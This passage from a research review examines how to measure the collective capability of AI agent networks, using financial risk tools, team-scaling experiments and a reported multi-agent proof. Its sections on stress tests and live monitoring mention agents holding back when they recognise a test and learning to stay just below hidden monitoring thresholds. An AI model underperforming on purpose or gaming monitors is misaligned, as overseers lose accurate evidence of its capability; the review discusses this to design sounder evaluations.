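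This is good evidence that a large population doesn't become capable just by being large, but much weaker evidence about what the same agents could do if somebody organised them. When agents responded to the questions that required scattered information, they often combined it correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was lack of participation, which an operator could fix by instructing the agents to answer.

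How dangerous a network is depends not only on its capability but also on what the agents can reach, which safeguards limit them, and what they are disposed to do. A team of agents that can break into a web browser may do no harm if it works on an isolated computer, or if its members refuse to attack real targets. Measuring capability shows what those protections have to withstand.

### Adapting the financial tools

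Comparing a group with its members is already part of Li and colleagues' definition, and Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for tasks that only a group can solve. The adaptations in this table go beyond both papers. They are inferences from how each financial tool works:

| Financial tool | Possible version for capability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CoVaR and ΔCoVaR | Compare the network's best score with and without one member | The other members may reorganise |
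| Shapley value | Test every possible group and divide the best score among the members | Up to 2ⁿ tests for n agents |
| Stress test | Try to draw out the network's strongest performance | Testers may miss the best arrangement |
| Map of exposures | Map the skills, tools and data that agents can combine | The map doesn't show how well they would combine them |
| Clearing model | No direct counterpart | It works out who bears a missed payment |
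| SRISK | No direct counterpart | It measures a shortage of capital |

The equivalent of ΔCoVaR is to remove an agent and see how far the network's best score falls. In the three-skill example, removing any agent reduces the score from 81% to zero. If a fourth agent duplicates one of the skills, removing only one of the two agents with that skill doesn't change the score. The remove-one rule has the same weakness when it is used to measure harm.

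Testers would have to let the remaining agents reorganise after each removal. Suppose one agent assigns work to nine others. If the tester removes it and changes nothing else, the nine sit idle and it looks indispensable, even though they might do just as well without it by sharing a message board.

Attribution carries over in principle, because the Shapley value can divide a score as easily as a loss. In the three-skill example, each agent would get 27 of the 81 points. The difficulty is the number of tests. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. If each agent works on the task for 12 hours, testing every group once would take 61,440 hours of agent time. If the ten agents were identical, ten tests would be enough before repeats, because only the size of the group would matter.

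Stress tests need the most rethinking. Bank supervisors use them to measure losses under bad conditions, but a test of what a network can do should give the agents generous time and useful tools, and try several ways of organising them. The result is a minimum, because a better arrangement may exist and agents that recognise a test may hold back.

A capability score also means little unless the tester reports how many attempts it took. Expected shortfall averages the worst outcomes, but when a checker can pick out the best attempt at a task, the best outcomes matter. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best score is 5.4 with one run, 7.1 with two and 9 with all five.

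### Signs of growing capability in a live network

Nobody can run controlled tests on a network that belongs to hundreds of companies. For such networks, Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for several signs:

- **Jointly solved tasks.** The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking.
- **Sudden gains.** Problem-solving improves abruptly across the group, especially if its members are also acquiring resources and coordinating more closely.
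- **Stable, dense subgroups.** A map of who communicates with whom shows a cluster that exchanges a lot of information and stays together.

They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. If general capability builds up gradually, there may be no single moment for an alarm to detect, so they recommend monitoring trends as well as thresholds.

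The first sign is the most direct, but confirming it requires testing the members individually. The other two are more ambiguous, because a sudden gain might come from an upgrade to one shared model, and a stable subgroup might be a hospital's agents placing orders with the same suppliers every day. These signs are most useful for deciding which groups to test first. Following a subgroup over time is also difficult, because owners can delete and copy agents, and agents can create helpers of their own.

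Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn fixed thresholds and stay just below them, for example by spacing out their transactions. They therefore want the thresholds to change and to remain hidden from the agents, as in a financial audit. This would make the thresholds harder to game, but it has the same drawback as keeping a bank stress test's models secret, because outsiders couldn't check whether the thresholds made sense.

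*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a mechanism for sudden gains. In its model, pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go first or give way. If one goes and the other gives way, they earn 6 and 2, an average of 4. If they have no way to settle who goes first, they average 2.5. Agents can do better by reading a noisy signal of the roles each has played before. Whether lasting roles emerge depends on the product of four quantities: how long the record of past roles persists, how well agents interpret it, how accurately the channel carries it, and how strong the shared conventions are.

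When the product is above 1, the roles reinforce themselves. If it is 0.8, making the channel 30% more accurate raises it to 1.04, even though the agents are no more capable than before. Puelma Touzel also derives an early warning from how the agents' records vary together before the threshold, which indicates whether roles will appear one after another or all at once. The warning depends on enough data and slowly changing conventions. Learning who goes first in a simple game also falls far short of general capability, so the model shows how an abrupt change could happen but not that one is likely.

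Detecting any of these signs requires someone who can see the interactions. A platform operator can map them if every message passes through its system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that open environments have no such operator, and calls detecting concentrated capability across a whole population an open problem. Companies could voluntarily pool their partial records, but methods for doing so are at an early stage.

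### When adding agents helps

Controlled experiments provide better evidence, though mostly about small teams that a researcher has organised. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They gave both the same tools and instructions, and roughly the same total budget. The four designs were agents working separately, a manager with workers, agents talking as equals, and a mixture of the last two. These are the average scores across models:

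| Task | Single agent | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Across all the designs and tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. That average can help a company decide whether to use teams by default, but it is a poor measure of capability, for which the best design matters more than the typical one. Picking the best of four designs after seeing the results slightly overstates how well teams do, so gains of a few points are weak evidence. The 28-point gain in financial analysis is too large to dismiss for that reason.

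Judging from Kim and colleagues' logs, the results seem to differ so much because financial analysis is easier to divide usefully among agents than crafting in Minecraft. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing, and used much of its budget on messages. In financial analysis, separate agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and a manager could then combine their findings. This closely resembles Tomašev and colleagues' example of agents writing a financial report. But single agents already succeeded on about a third of the financial tasks, so the team was improving an existing ability.

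Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. This is only a tendency, as the office tasks show. The full formula explained just 37% of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it, but it picked the right design for 87% of the held-back cases. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier. Today's leading agents would score above 45% on many more of these tasks, so the benefits of teams may now lie in harder ones.

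Comparisons that don't control for the number of attempts can make teams of agents look much better than they are. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies to separate the effect of communication from the effect of extra attempts. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five agents that never communicated 74.7%. The debate did better than a single attempt because it used five agents, and communicating made them slightly less accurate.

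Across the studies that reported both comparisons, teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated attempts. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than repeated attempts or single agents with matched resources. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't describe all research on teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for a fair test is still sound. Researchers can credit communication with a gain only if they give the non-communicating agents at least as much of whatever resource they claim to have matched. The resources he lists are thinking, total text, money, time, independent attempts and use of outside tools.

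Other equal-budget tests mostly agree. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of the information it is given, or when the team has a larger budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a three-role team gained only 1.5 points, well within the range of chance. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) gave three-agent teams and single agents the same limit on model calls for hard maths problems. The team did better than the single agent when both used one model, but worse when both used another.

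Equal budgets matter less to someone assessing danger. If a team succeeds only because it uses ten times as much computing power, communication between its members doesn't explain the success, but the network can still do the task. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a result like this, with teams outperforming solo agents at writing programs but costing more and taking longer. An assessor should therefore test the network with the resources it has or could easily obtain, then run the equal-budget comparison to learn whether cutting communication would reduce its capability.

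A comparison with one agent working alone also has to specify how much of the evidence that agent has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a decision among five copies of a small model, so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong answer. After a debate, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of the debates.

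A network's advantage can come from access as much as from skill. An agent that fails because it lacks access to a database might do the whole task once somebody gives it the password. Testers should compare the group with individual members who have only their own access, to measure what the network adds as it stands. They should also compare it with one member who has everyone's access, to see whether a single agent could acquire the same capability just by gaining permissions.

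### Larger teams on longer tasks

Teams did much better in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used long tasks with automatic scoring. They ran up to 100 agents, all based on a fairly small open model, for 12 hours each on 12 tasks that included speeding up software, formalising mathematics and attacking a web browser. Team members shared a forum and had no manager. Counting only the best result from each side, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

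Their explanation is a formula for the best of several attempts, if scores follow a bell curve:

expected best score = average score + spread × a

Here the spread is the standard deviation, and *a* grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The predicted best is:

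- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

A team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it would need a much higher average to win. But large teams tended to settle on one approach, because agents copied each other's best solutions. The formula correctly predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It was less reliable where many attempts failed completely or scores reached a ceiling.

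On the hardest mathematical task, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of the ten teams scored 54.8. The gain was smaller on the browser attack, where the teams' best result was 17% higher. Wang and colleagues warn that capability tests of single agents may therefore understate what teams can do. Even a tester who ran the single agent 100 times would have underestimated the teams on most of these tasks.

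Limiting the capability of each model may not limit the capability of the network. Wang and colleagues compared several teams of a small model with five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, at the same total price. The teams won on four of eight tasks. However, teams of more than ten agents were tested only one to five times per size, and the forum used by the largest teams showed only recent and unread posts. The method also needs a reliable way to identify the best answer, which many tasks lack.

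Wang and colleagues compared teams with and without a manager on three tasks, and adding a manager made the teams worse on all three, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. But in Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, a team with a manager was the best design. A tester who tried only one design could therefore miss a network's best performance.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

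The largest reported example of agents working together had no such controls. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, amid a dispute over credit with two mathematicians working on related questions. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces.

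OpenAI doesn't report how a single agent would have done. The result shows that the whole arrangement could solve the problem, but not how much the agents' cooperation contributed. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version partway through. Staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. Staff also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the work relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

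A single agent couldn't use the same amount of computing power in a reasonable time. At 100 tokens a second, it would need about 41 years to write 130 billion. Several comparisons would be needed to separate the possible explanations:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One agent for 88 hours | Whether the model could do it without a large budget |
| 10,000 agents that can't communicate | Whether many separate attempts were enough |
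| 100 separate groups of 100 | Whether the agents had to work as one very large group |

Each comparison would have to use the same model versions, tools and starting hints. The agents that can't communicate also shouldn't receive ideas collected from other groups. If they still found the proof, the network's contribution would be the number of attempts. If they repeatedly failed while the connected agents succeeded, that would be strong evidence that communication mattered.

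One run of each arrangement would not be enough, because a method that works only 5% of the time can succeed on its first try, and a good method can fail once by chance. Repeating the experiment would be expensive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The proof is also public now, so a fair repeat would need a model and a copy of the internet from before the proof was released. Testing all the arrangements on a problem that is still open would remove that need, but it might take a long time for any of them to succeed.
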